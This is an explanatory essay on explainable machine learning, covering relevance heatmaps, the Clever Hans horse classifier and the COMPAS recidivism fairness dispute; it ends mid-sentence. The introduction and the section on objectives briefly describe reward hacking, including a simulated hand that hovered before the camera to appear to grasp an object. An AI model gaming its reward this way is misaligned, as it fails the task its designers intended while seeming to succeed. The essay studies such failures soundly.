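# Why explainability matters for deployed machine-learning models: biased decisions and reward hacking

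## What explainability is and why a high test score can mislead

Explainability is the degree to which people can learn how a machine-learning model reached its outputs. A rejected applicant may want to know why a bank's model turned down a loan, and an engineer may want to know why a robot took one route rather than another. The output alone doesn't tell them. The research field that studies such questions is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, and its terms are loosely defined. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argued that "interpretability", another common term in the field, had no agreed meaning. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim defined it broadly, roughly as the ability to present something to a human in terms the human can understand. People who want explainability most often cite two kinds of failure: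 decision systems that treat groups of people unequally, and reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on the measure its designers gave it but fails at the task they had in mind.

People wanted computer programs to explain themselves long before today's machine-learning models. In the 1970s the developers of MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections, let users ask why it had asked a question and how it had reached a conclusion. People had written MYCIN's rules by hand, so it could answer by listing the rules it had applied. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and lay users would more readily accept a program that could explain itself. Models that learn from data produce no such list of rules. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme on this problem from 2017 to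 2021, which Gunning (2016) presented to prospective researchers in August 2016 in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The subject was also in the news in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a proprietary crime-risk score widely used in US courts, of racial bias, and the European Union adopted a data protection law that many read as granting a right to an explanation.

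### Training, testing and reward

In supervised learning, developers collect examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs marked "horse" or "no horse", and choose a measure of error. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) gives the squared deviation, (h(x) − y)², as a common choice for numerical predictions, where h(x) is the model's output for an input x and y is the true value. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the total error on the training examples is small. A model could achieve this by memorising those examples, so developers hold back other examples and score the finished model on them. When people call a model accurate, they usually mean that this test score is high. The score estimates only how well the model will do on new cases from the same source as the test data.

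In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. It observes the state of its environment and acts, and a reward function written by the designers returns a number that rates the result. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) describes what the agent learns as a policy, a rule linking states to actions that maximises the cumulative reward. Because rewards are summed over time, an agent can learn to give up some now for more later. There is also no separate set of correct answers to check the agent against, and developers commonly judge it by its total reward, the same quantity it was trained to maximise.

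### Black boxes, and two ways of dealing with them

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two reasons people call a model a black box. Its function may be too complicated for any human to follow, as deep neural networks tend to be, or a company may keep it secret. Disclosing a complicated model does almost nothing to make it understandable, since a reader learns little from millions of network parameters. A secret formula, however, might be short enough to understand once it is disclosed.

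Developers can handle a model's complexity in two ways. They can build an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly, such as a shallow decision tree or a short list of if-then rules. Or they can keep the black box and use a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation of it. One common form is the surrogate model, a simple model that developers fit to the black box's outputs and examine in its place.

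Rudin thinks post-hoc explanation is a mistake when the stakes are high, because the explanation can't be completely faithful, meaning it can't fully match what the model computes. If it did, it would be the same function as the black box, and nobody would need the black box. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time misleads in one case out of ten. Even a surrogate that always gives the same output may use different inputs to reach it. This objection seems correct and serious when a judge or a patient has to rely on the explanation of a particular decision. It is less serious when a developer treats the explanation as a lead to check by experiment, since a wrong lead then wastes only some time.

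Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models are less accurate. DARPA illustrated its programme with a graph that places deep learning high on performance and low on explainability, and decision trees at the opposite end. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, call the graph notional; Rudin objects that it has no units on its axes and no data behind it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they found faults in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions considerably. Her claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of past offences. She grants that deep learning has brought major gains with images,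 where it is also much harder to say what an interpretable model would be.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation gives the reasons for a single decision, such as the refusal of one loan, while a global explanation describes the patterns a model uses in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that someone who needs a decision justified wants a local explanation, while someone looking for bias wants a global one. The two kinds can lead to different conclusions, because each refusal may look reasonable by itself while the refusals together do not.

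### Dividing an output among its inputs

Many local explanations are feature attributions, which divide a model's output among its inputs to show how much each contributed. In a linear model, the output is a sum of terms, each an input multiplied by its weight, and each term is that input's contribution. A deep network has many layers of non-linear steps between input and output, so the contributions cannot be calculated this way.

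Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, carries the bookkeeping through the layers. It starts from the output, say the score for "horse", and treats that number as a quantity of relevance to hand back. Every neuron divides the relevance it holds among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. Suppose a neuron holds a relevance of 6, and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −1, which add up to 3. Their shares are 6 × 3/3 = 6, 6 × 1/3 = 2 and 6 × (−1)/3 = −2, and these again total 6. The procedure repeats, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Since no layer gains or loses relevance, the pixel scores R add up to the model's output f(x):

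f(x) = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d

where d is the number of pixels. A positive score marks evidence for the category and a negative score evidence against it. Colouring each pixel by its score gives a heatmap.

An explanation's scores can sum to the model's output and still be wrong. Bach and colleagues note that many different divisions satisfy the equation, and they construct one for a linear model in which every input gets the same sign as the output, so no input could ever count as evidence against it. The rule also divides by a number close to zero where positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and the usual repair, adding a constant to the denominator, means some relevance is gained or lost. Researchers therefore also test heatmaps by scrambling the highest-scoring regions first and checking whether the model's prediction falls faster than when they scramble regions at random. In *Analyzing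 Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) ran this test on an image classifier of an older design. The repaired rule gave the best heatmaps, even though its scores no longer summed exactly to the output, and they beat the random order by enough to be worth using. Those heatmaps then produced a finding that is now one of the field's standard examples.

### The horses and the source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account. It compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches and classifies the summary with a linear model. The other was a deep neural network trained on ImageNet, a far larger image collection, and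 then adapted to PASCAL VOC. The two were almost equal on horses in average precision, which is high when a model ranks the true horse pictures above the rest. The Fisher vector classifier scored 80.45% and the network 81.60%. Across all 20 categories the network led by 72.12% to 59.99%, so horses looked like one of the Fisher vector classifier's successes.

The network's heatmaps showed relevance on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's showed it mostly in the lower left corner, on a small source tag crediting the photograph's origin. Averaging heatmaps over many horse pictures left the same corner bright, so the pattern was not limited to one image. The researchers then checked the photographs and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures, and the tags were distinctive of that class.

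When they then cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the classifier classified the picture as a horse. The researchers called this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

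The test score could not have exposed the problem, because the training and test photographs came from the same collection and the tags appeared in both. Detecting the tag helped the classifier answer correctly on this benchmark, and a larger test set from the same source would not have changed that. The tag cannot account for the whole score, since four fifths of the horse pictures lacked it. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps automatically and found that the classifier recognised horses in several ways. It used the horse with its rider, the hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping, and the tag, in both portrait and landscape pictures. It also used shortcuts for other categories. It recognised boats largely by the water under them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land an aeroplane.

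The neural network also relied on an irrelevant cue. Each photograph was padded to a square before the network processed it, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by this padding, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. The researchers missed this when they inspected the heatmaps by eye, but the automatic grouping revealed it.

The heatmap prompted the edits that proved the tag drove the answer. Anyone able to run the classifier could have made those edits without seeing inside it, but for almost a decade nobody working with the benchmark had thought to. Rudin objects that such maps show which part of an image mattered but not what the model did with it. She prints two maps for one photograph, the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the evidence for "transverse flute", that look essentially alike. The horse photographs were an easy case because nothing in that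 corner belonged to an animal, so location was enough. If the relevance had fallen on the horse's flank, the map could not have distinguished a model that had learned the shape of a horse from one that had learned the colour brown.

### What the objective leaves out

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanation arises when people have formalised a problem incompletely, so that something they care about is missing from the objective and therefore from the test. Machines that sort mail by postal code or steer aircraft away from collisions don't need to explain themselves, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because long study and use have shown that the system works. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but they can't do this for a requirement that nobody wrote down.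 The objective for the horse classifier was to match the labels in one collection of photographs, and the unwritten requirement was to do so in a way that would also work on photographs from elsewhere.

Biased decisions fall under the category that Doshi-Velez and Kim call ethics. A lender may want a fair model but have an idea of fairness too abstract to encode in full. Even if the lender builds in protections for certain groups, there may be biases that nobody considered beforehand. A model trained only to predict repayment minimises its total error, regardless of which groups the errors fall on.

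Reward hacking falls under their heading of mismatched objectives, where the system optimises a stand-in for the real goal. Their example is a clinical system tuned to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. Reinforcement learning has starker examples, such as a simulated hand that learned to hover between an object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The unfair lender's model has low error and the hovering hand earns high reward, so a score computed from the same measure used in training does not reveal either problem.

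People can also find such a gap without explaining the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that researchers on fairness and privacy have formally defined what they want and made good progress without interpretability. Once people can state the missing requirement as a quantity, such as how often a model wrongly flags members of each group, they can measure it from the model's outputs alone. This weakens the case for explanation when people already know what to measure, but not when the problem is one nobody has thought to measure. Before the heatmaps, for example, no one had a reason to score a classifier separately on horse pictures with and without a source tag.

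## The COMPAS dispute: equal accuracy and unequal errors

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from Northpointe, now called Equivant, that estimates, among other things, how likely a person is to reoffend. According to Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, it uses 137 questions about criminal history, social environment, personality and attitudes. Staff take some answers from official records and the rest from the defendant. Each score uses only some of the answers. The score for violent reoffending has five inputs: history of violence, history of noncompliance, problems with work or education, current age, and age at first arrest. Northpointe has published which variables enter each score but keeps their weights secret.

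The software turns the weighted answers into a score from 1 to 10 by comparing the person with a reference population. A score of 8 means that the person ranks between the 70th and 80th percentiles of that population, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, though some jurisdictions use different cutoffs.

Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants or hold them in jail before trial. Other places use them for sentencing or managing prisoners. Severson reports that hundreds of US jurisdictions have adopted COMPAS, and the New Mexico jail in that study uses it within 72 hours of admission to decide how securely to house people.

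### ProPublica's test

In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) accused COMPAS of racial bias. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes the method. Through a public records request, the journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched these people to the county's criminal records up to April 2016 by name and date of birth. A check of 400 cases suggested that slightly under 4% of the matches were wrong.

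They counted a person as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Their error analysis covered 7,214 people. They treated medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervising agencies take more interest in these than in low scores. The table gives the results for the two largest groups.

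| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate (share with a new arrest) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value | 0.63 | 0.59 |

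The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had a medium or high score. It was 44.85% for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.45% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low score. It was higher for white defendants, at nearly half, than for black defendants, at 28%.

Some critics thought it unfair to count medium scores as predictions of reoffending. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that error rates differed between the two groups across the range of possible cut-offs, and also among defendants with few or no prior offences. Differences in age, sex, prior record and charge accounted for part of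 the gap in false positives, but a large part remained unexplained.

Chouldechova also calculated how such a gap could affect sentences under a deliberately crude rule that gives everyone above the cut-off the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups is then the range of penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If penalties run from nothing to twelve months, ProPublica's figures give 12 × (0.4485 − 0.2345), or about two and a half months more for black defendants. Judges don't follow scores this mechanically, so the real effect depends on how much weight they give the scores.

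### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of racial bias "unequivocally". The company argued that a score meant the same thing for both groups. A judge at a bail hearing has a defendant's score but doesn't know whether the defendant will reoffend, so the judge needs to know how often people with that score do. The positive predictive value measures this, and it was similar for the two groups. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest.

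The scores also ranked people about equally well within each group. ProPublica found that COMPAS put 62.3% of randomly chosen pairs of black defendants in the right order of risk, and 62.5% of pairs of white defendants. Guessing would give 50%, and Northpointe had described 70% as typical of satisfactory accuracy.

The labels meant only approximately the same thing for black and white defendants. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of black defendants and 29% of white defendants were arrested again. With either label, black defendants were arrested again somewhat more often than white defendants. By Northpointe's standard, any unfairness in the labels slightly favoured black defendants, the opposite of what ProPublica had alleged.

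### Why both sets of figures are correct

ProPublica and Northpointe were reading the same counts in different directions, and a short piece of algebra connects their results. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them will have a new arrest and (1 − p)N will not. The score flags all of the pN except the share it misses, which makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags, where FNR is the false negative rate. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of all flags that are correct, so each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate, FPR, and N cancels:

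FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's counts fit, as they must:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

The equation shows how much of the gap would remain if the score had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups. If white defendants kept their own base rate but had the black group's values for these two measures, their false positive rate would be 0.649 × 0.588 × 0.720, or about 27.5%. That is four points higher than the real figure and still 17 points below the black defendants' 44.85%. The remaining difference comes entirely from the first factor, p/(1 − p), which is 1.63 times as large for the black group. The calculation can't identify causes, since no developer can set a real score's predictive value and miss rate independently of the people it is applied to. But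 it does show that, with these base rates, false positive rates would be unequal even if a score satisfied Northpointe's standard exactly and missed the same share of reoffenders in each group.

Chouldechova concluded that if two groups have different base rates and a score has the same positive predictive value for both, its false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal across the groups. The exception is a positive predictive value of 1, which makes the right-hand side of the equation zero whatever the base rate. Such a score would never flag anyone wrongly, and no tool for predicting crime comes close to that.

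Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, without any cut-off. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people given a 30% risk, 30% should turn out to reoffend, in each group separately, and likewise for every other level of risk.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
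- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the available information allows perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires data close to one of those two cases. The theorem applies whether algorithms or people produce the scores, so a county that replaced COMPAS with judges' own estimates of each defendant's risk would face the same conflict.

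These theorems prove that some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable once the score had roughly equal predictive value for groups with different base rates. They don't clear COMPAS, as people sometimes assume, because they don't establish that equal predictive value was the right requirement, and a county could choose a different one. Under one alternative that Chouldechova calculated, the black group's predictive value is held at the white group's 0.59 and its false positive rate falls to the white group's level, but the score misses about 70% of black reoffenders instead of 28%. A less drastic option is to let the predictive values differ by using a different cut-off for each group. Even a small difference allows a wide range of error rates, and Chouldechova thinks this may be the better approach in some cases. However, two people with the same score could then be treated differently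 because of their race.

### An error in the data

Researchers had used ProPublica's files for three years before *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported a serious mistake in them. Barenstein found it by plotting the dates on which defendants were scored. The records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one, so the file contained 998 extra reoffenders and no non-reoffenders from the same period.

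Removing these 998 people lowers the share of defendants with a new arrest within two years from 45.1% to 36.2%, but it doesn't change ProPublica's main finding. The false positive rates stay the same because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and the mistake did not affect that group. The false negative rates barely change because the extra reoffenders had much the same mix of scores as the others.

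The correction does change the positive predictive values, to 0.55 for black defendants and 0.49 for white defendants. This is more awkward for Northpointe, which had used the same files without noticing the mistake. About half of white defendants with a medium or high score had no new arrest, and the difference in predictive value between the groups grows from roughly four points to six. The two standards still conflict. On Barenstein's corrected counts, the base rates are 43% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the base-rate factor in the equation is 1.73 times as large for black defendants, slightly more than before.

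On the corrected data, COMPAS was also only slightly more accurate than predicting no new arrest for every defendant. With medium and high scores counted as predictions of a new arrest, it was right about 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the blanket prediction. The comparison is a little unfair to COMPAS, because courts use the scores to rank people and a blanket prediction ranks no one, but it suggests how uninformative a single accuracy figure is here.

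The corrected files still have another weakness. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) points out that some people return to custody for breaking a rule that is not a crime, such as a condition of release. It treats this as a form of missing data, because once they are back in custody, nobody can observe when they would have reoffended. ProPublica's error rates therefore differ from the ones it meant to compare. The effect on each group's figures depends on how often its members return to custody in this way.

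### Arrests and crimes

Every figure so far uses new arrests to measure new crimes. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many offenders never enter the records, so some people ProPublica counted as false positives probably did reoffend. These gaps in the records would distort the two groups' base rates in the same proportion only if police caught the same share of reoffenders in each group.

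If two groups of 1,000 people each include 400 who reoffend, and police arrest 300 of the reoffenders in one group and 200 in the other, the recorded base rates will be 30% and 20% even though the groups behaved identically. A score that predicts arrest accurately will rate the more heavily policed group as riskier. It will still pass Northpointe's test, because a given score will correspond to the same chance of arrest in both groups. ProPublica's test is also flawed here, because the false positive rates don't describe comparable people. The 800 people with no new arrest in the lightly policed group include 200 undetected reoffenders, while the 700 in the other group include 100.

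How much of this happened in Broward County is unknown. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) looked for signs of it in the COMPAS data on violent reoffending. Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, but their false positive rate was 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). This fits the paper's theory that closer surveillance adds entries to people's records and that false positives then rise faster than the entries. It would also fit a real difference in past behaviour, and the paper presents the comparison as an illustration, not as evidence of cause.

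In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute the argument that adjusting scores for fairness makes them less accurate and so leads to more crime. They answer that the lost accuracy is accuracy at predicting arrests. If arrests reflect biased policing, an adjusted score may be worse at predicting arrests but just as good, or even better, at predicting crime. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the adjustment obviously leads to more crime, but it doesn't establish that the adjustment causes no additional crime. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that from these data, since, as they observe, reliable figures exist only for arrests.

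They also conclude, using methods designed to separate cause from correlation, that models such as COMPAS amplify the racial bias already present in their training data. Their evidence seems too weak to support this claim. They call ProPublica's file the COMPAS training dataset, but it consists of people whom COMPAS had already scored. Northpointe's development data are not public, as Barenstein notes, and neither are the formula's weights. An analysis of ProPublica's file can show what other models learn from Broward's arrest records and how COMPAS scores relate to race in that county, but not how much bias Northpointe's formula added to its development data.

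### Finding the gap and finding its cause

ProPublica found the unequal error rates without seeing any part of the formula. It needed the scores, the arrest records, each defendant's race and a decision about which errors to count. Publishing the whole formula would not have made the false positive rates easier to calculate, because they depend on what happened to defendants after they were scored. But someone still has to compare the results by race. Severson's validation of COMPAS in New Mexico, which covers 40,170 jail bookings from 2021 to 2024, compares the tool's performance across age groups and between men and women, but not between races.

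Several quite different models could have produced ProPublica's table, so the table doesn't show what caused the gap. The formula might give weight to race or to a proxy for it. It might use only a person's record and age, in which case the gap would come from differences in those. The records themselves might reflect where police patrol and whom they stop. ProPublica also ran a regression of the scores on race and other characteristics, but a pattern in the outputs can't reveal which inputs the formula used. Access to the formula's inputs and weights would show which inputs it used, but not whether the arrest records fairly represented who had committed crimes, because the formula contains no information about crimes that never led to an arrest.

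## Does COMPAS use race? What outsiders could and could not learn

ProPublica also ran a regression on 6,172 defendants to find out what drove the scores. The regression predicted who had a medium or high score from race, sex, age, number of prior offences, type of charge, and whether police arrested the person again within two years. ProPublica reported that, with the other factors held fixed, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. The regression can't establish that the formula adds points for being black.

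Even the 45% describes only one type of defendant. ProPublica used a logistic regression, which adds up a term for each factor and converts the total into a probability. The term for black defendants is 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a medium or high score by e^0.477, or 1.61. The effect on the probability depends on the other terms. For a man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge and has no prior offences and no later arrest, ProPublica's coefficients give a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score if he is white and 25.9% if he is black, which is 45% higher. If he has five prior offences, the chances are 45.5% and 57.3%, and the second is only 26% higher.

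### What a surrogate can't show

ProPublica's regression is a surrogate model, because it imitates COMPAS using whatever inputs the journalists could obtain. Its coefficients show which inputs help to predict the scores, but an input can do that without being in COMPAS's formula. For example, a new arrest within two years has a weight of 0.686, more than race has, even though Northpointe's software calculated the scores before those arrests. ProPublica included later arrests to compare people with the same outcome. Later arrests presumably help to predict the scores because people who were arrested again had tended to give riskier answers on the questionnaire, and ProPublica didn't have most of those answers. Race could have a large weight for the same reason.

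Measuring an input too coarsely has a similar effect. ProPublica sorted defendants into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. If a score were 50 minus a person's age, and black defendants in the middle group averaged 30 years old and white defendants 36, their average scores would be 20 and 14. A regression that included only age group and race would attribute the six-point difference to race, although the score depends only on age. The actual median age at assessment in Broward County was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants.

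Rudin suggests that this may be the main flaw criminologists found in ProPublica's analysis. Age and criminal history correlate with race in all the datasets she has worked with, so a surrogate that predicts a person will be arrested "because they are black" could match a model's outputs well even if the model uses only age and criminal history. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp had already objected in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and did not show that COMPAS was biased.

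The vendor, equivant, maintains in *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* that race is not a data element in the assessment. If so, the formula doesn't use race directly, but it could still use proxies for race, such as the answer to a question about how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage. Outsiders therefore wanted to know whether the scores depend on race through anything other than age and criminal history.

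### Subtracting age from the score

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to answer this by reconstructing part of the formula. They started from the equation for the violent score in Northpointe's guide for practitioners:

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

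The software later converts the raw score to the 1–10 scale, and the w's are secret weights. Each of the last three inputs is a subscale that combines several questionnaire answers. The general score has the same form with partly different subscales: criminal involvement, substance abuse, and vocation and education. In both scores, only the two ages can lower the total.

The reconstruction relies on people with no arrests before the current one. Those who also get the lowest possible value on every subscale should have the lowest raw score possible for their age. So if Rudin and colleagues plotted everyone's raw score against age, the bottom edge of the points should show what age alone contributes. If the guide's equation were exact, that edge would be a straight line.

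The edge curved. After removing fewer than ten people whose ages looked wrong, they fitted joined straight segments to 100 people with no known contribution from any subscale. For the general score this gave:

- up to age 33.27: −0.056 × age − 0.181
- from 33.27 to 49.82: −0.033 × age − 0.961
- above 49.82: −0.021 × age − 1.534

Aging from 20 to 30 therefore lowers the score by 0.56, but aging from 50 to 60 lowers it by only 0.21. They next subtracted this age term from each defendant's raw score. For example, a 30-year-old with a raw score of −0.5 has an age term of −1.86, which leaves 1.36 for the rest of the formula to account for.

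Finally, they trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder from criminal history and the two ages, each with and without race as an input. For the general score, the table gives the root mean square error, which is roughly how far off a typical prediction was.

| Model | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
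| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

Adding race barely improved the predictions, and results for the violent score were similar. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), an earlier version of the work, reports 0.520 instead of 0.521 for boosted trees without race and wrongly says that ProPublica treated age as linear.

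The evidence may not support the word "weak". Suppose that half the defendants are black, as in ProPublica's sample, and that their remainders are on average d higher than those of otherwise similar defendants. A model without race can at best predict the midpoint between the groups, which is off by d/2 for everyone, so its mean squared error rises by d²/4. For boosted trees the rise is 0.521² − 0.506², or 0.0154, which makes d about 0.25. The other three models give 0.20 to 0.22. On the fitted curve, a young defendant has to get more than four years older for the score to fall by 0.25. This calculation is rough and assumes that the other inputs carry no information about race. If they carry some, the difference between the groups would have to be larger to produce the same rise in error. So these results rule out a very large effect of race, but not one that would matter to a defendant near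 a cut-off.

A difference of that size would not mean that the formula contains race, either. Rudin and colleagues did not have the 12 questions on vocation and education or the 10 on substance abuse, and they expected both subscales to correlate strongly with race. The objection to ProPublica's surrogate also applies in reverse. If other inputs predict race well, a surrogate can approximate the original without using race, even when the original uses it.

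### Why it remains a conjecture

Rudin and colleagues call their age curve a conjecture because only Northpointe can check it. They assume that the formula adds up a separate contribution from each input, and that no input except the two ages can lower the score. They also need the data to include, for most ages, at least one person who has the minimum on every subscale. They could confirm this for criminal involvement and partly confirm it for violence and noncompliance, but they could not check it for the other two subscales.

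This last assumption looks weakest for the youngest defendants. A subscale about jobs and training may well give nearly every teenager some points. The bottom edge would then be above the true age term at those ages, which could make a straight line look curved.

Northpointe's reply, however, makes a curve more likely. Jackson and Mendoza, who answered for the company, called the guide's equation "a clearly informal description" and said that transformations of variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote the reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. They took it to mean that the formula may transform age, and asked how a reader was supposed to know that an equation was informal.

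Other points in Northpointe's reply weakened the analysis more. Rudin and colleagues had found surprisingly little connection between the remainder and criminal history, so they suspected that COMPAS relied heavily on socioeconomic questions instead. Northpointe pointed out that the researchers had counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When the researchers recounted using arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history, so their earlier finding may have come partly from using the wrong counts. Northpointe also objected that their models "without age" still included age at first arrest. The researchers answered that they could find no dependence on that variable either.

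The reconstruction doesn't change ProPublica's error rates, which come from counting outcomes, but it suggests how much of the gap could arise without using race. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants. The gap for COMPAS was about 21 points, so they overstate the result when they describe the rule as being as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. They also report that a simple model using age and number of prior offences has a gap as large as that of COMPAS, which makes it a better example.

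### Two correct answers about the same model

Even with full access to a formula, people could not settle whether it uses race until they agreed on what "use" means. Shapley values, a widely used form of feature attribution, illustrate the problem. They come from a game theory rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. To apply the rule to a model, an analyst reveals a person's features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

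Suppose a model's only input is neighbourhood. It outputs 1 for residents of the north side and 0 for everyone else. Half the population lives on the north side, where everyone is black, and everyone elsewhere is white. The average output is 0.5, so the Shapley values for a north-side resident must add up to 0.5, the difference between that resident's output and the average.

The calculation requires the model's expected output when only the person's race is known, and there are two common ways to get it. In the interventional version, the analyst sets race to "black" and draws the neighbourhood at random from the whole population. The expected output stays at 0.5 because the model ignores race. In the conditional version, the analyst draws the neighbourhood only from people who are black. All of them live on the north side, so the expected output is 1.

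| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing revealed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, only neighbourhood revealed | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, only race revealed | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected output, both revealed | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of neighbourhood | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of race | 0 | 0.25 |

In the interventional version, neighbourhood adds 0.5 and race adds nothing, whichever the analyst reveals first. In the conditional version, the feature revealed first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25. Both sets of values add up to 0.5, and both are correct. The interventional values describe what would happen if someone changed only the race field, while the conditional values describe how much a person's race reveals about the output. A vendor could truthfully report 0 for race, and a civil rights group could just as truthfully report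 0.25.

Outsiders studying COMPAS could not have calculated the interventional version. It requires running the model on combinations that don't occur in the data, such as a white resident of the north side, and they had only the scores of real defendants. In the example, those scores would fit a model that uses only race exactly as well as one that uses only neighbourhood. Real data are less extreme, but the ambiguity remains, and Fisher, Rudin and Dominici studied it in 2018. They looked for the models that depend most and least on race among all those that approximate COMPAS well. Reporting that range seems more honest than reporting the coefficient from one regression.

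### When explanation methods disagree

Analysts who do have access to a model still have to choose an attribution method. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on models trained to predict whether COMPAS rated a defendant high or low risk. The data covered 4,937 defendants and seven features, including race and whether the person reoffended within two years. Because the researchers trained the models themselves, the results concern the methods and not Northpointe's formula. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) criticises the routine use of ProPublica's data as a benchmark.

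Two of the methods work by altering the inputs. LIME makes many slightly changed copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. The other four use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes:

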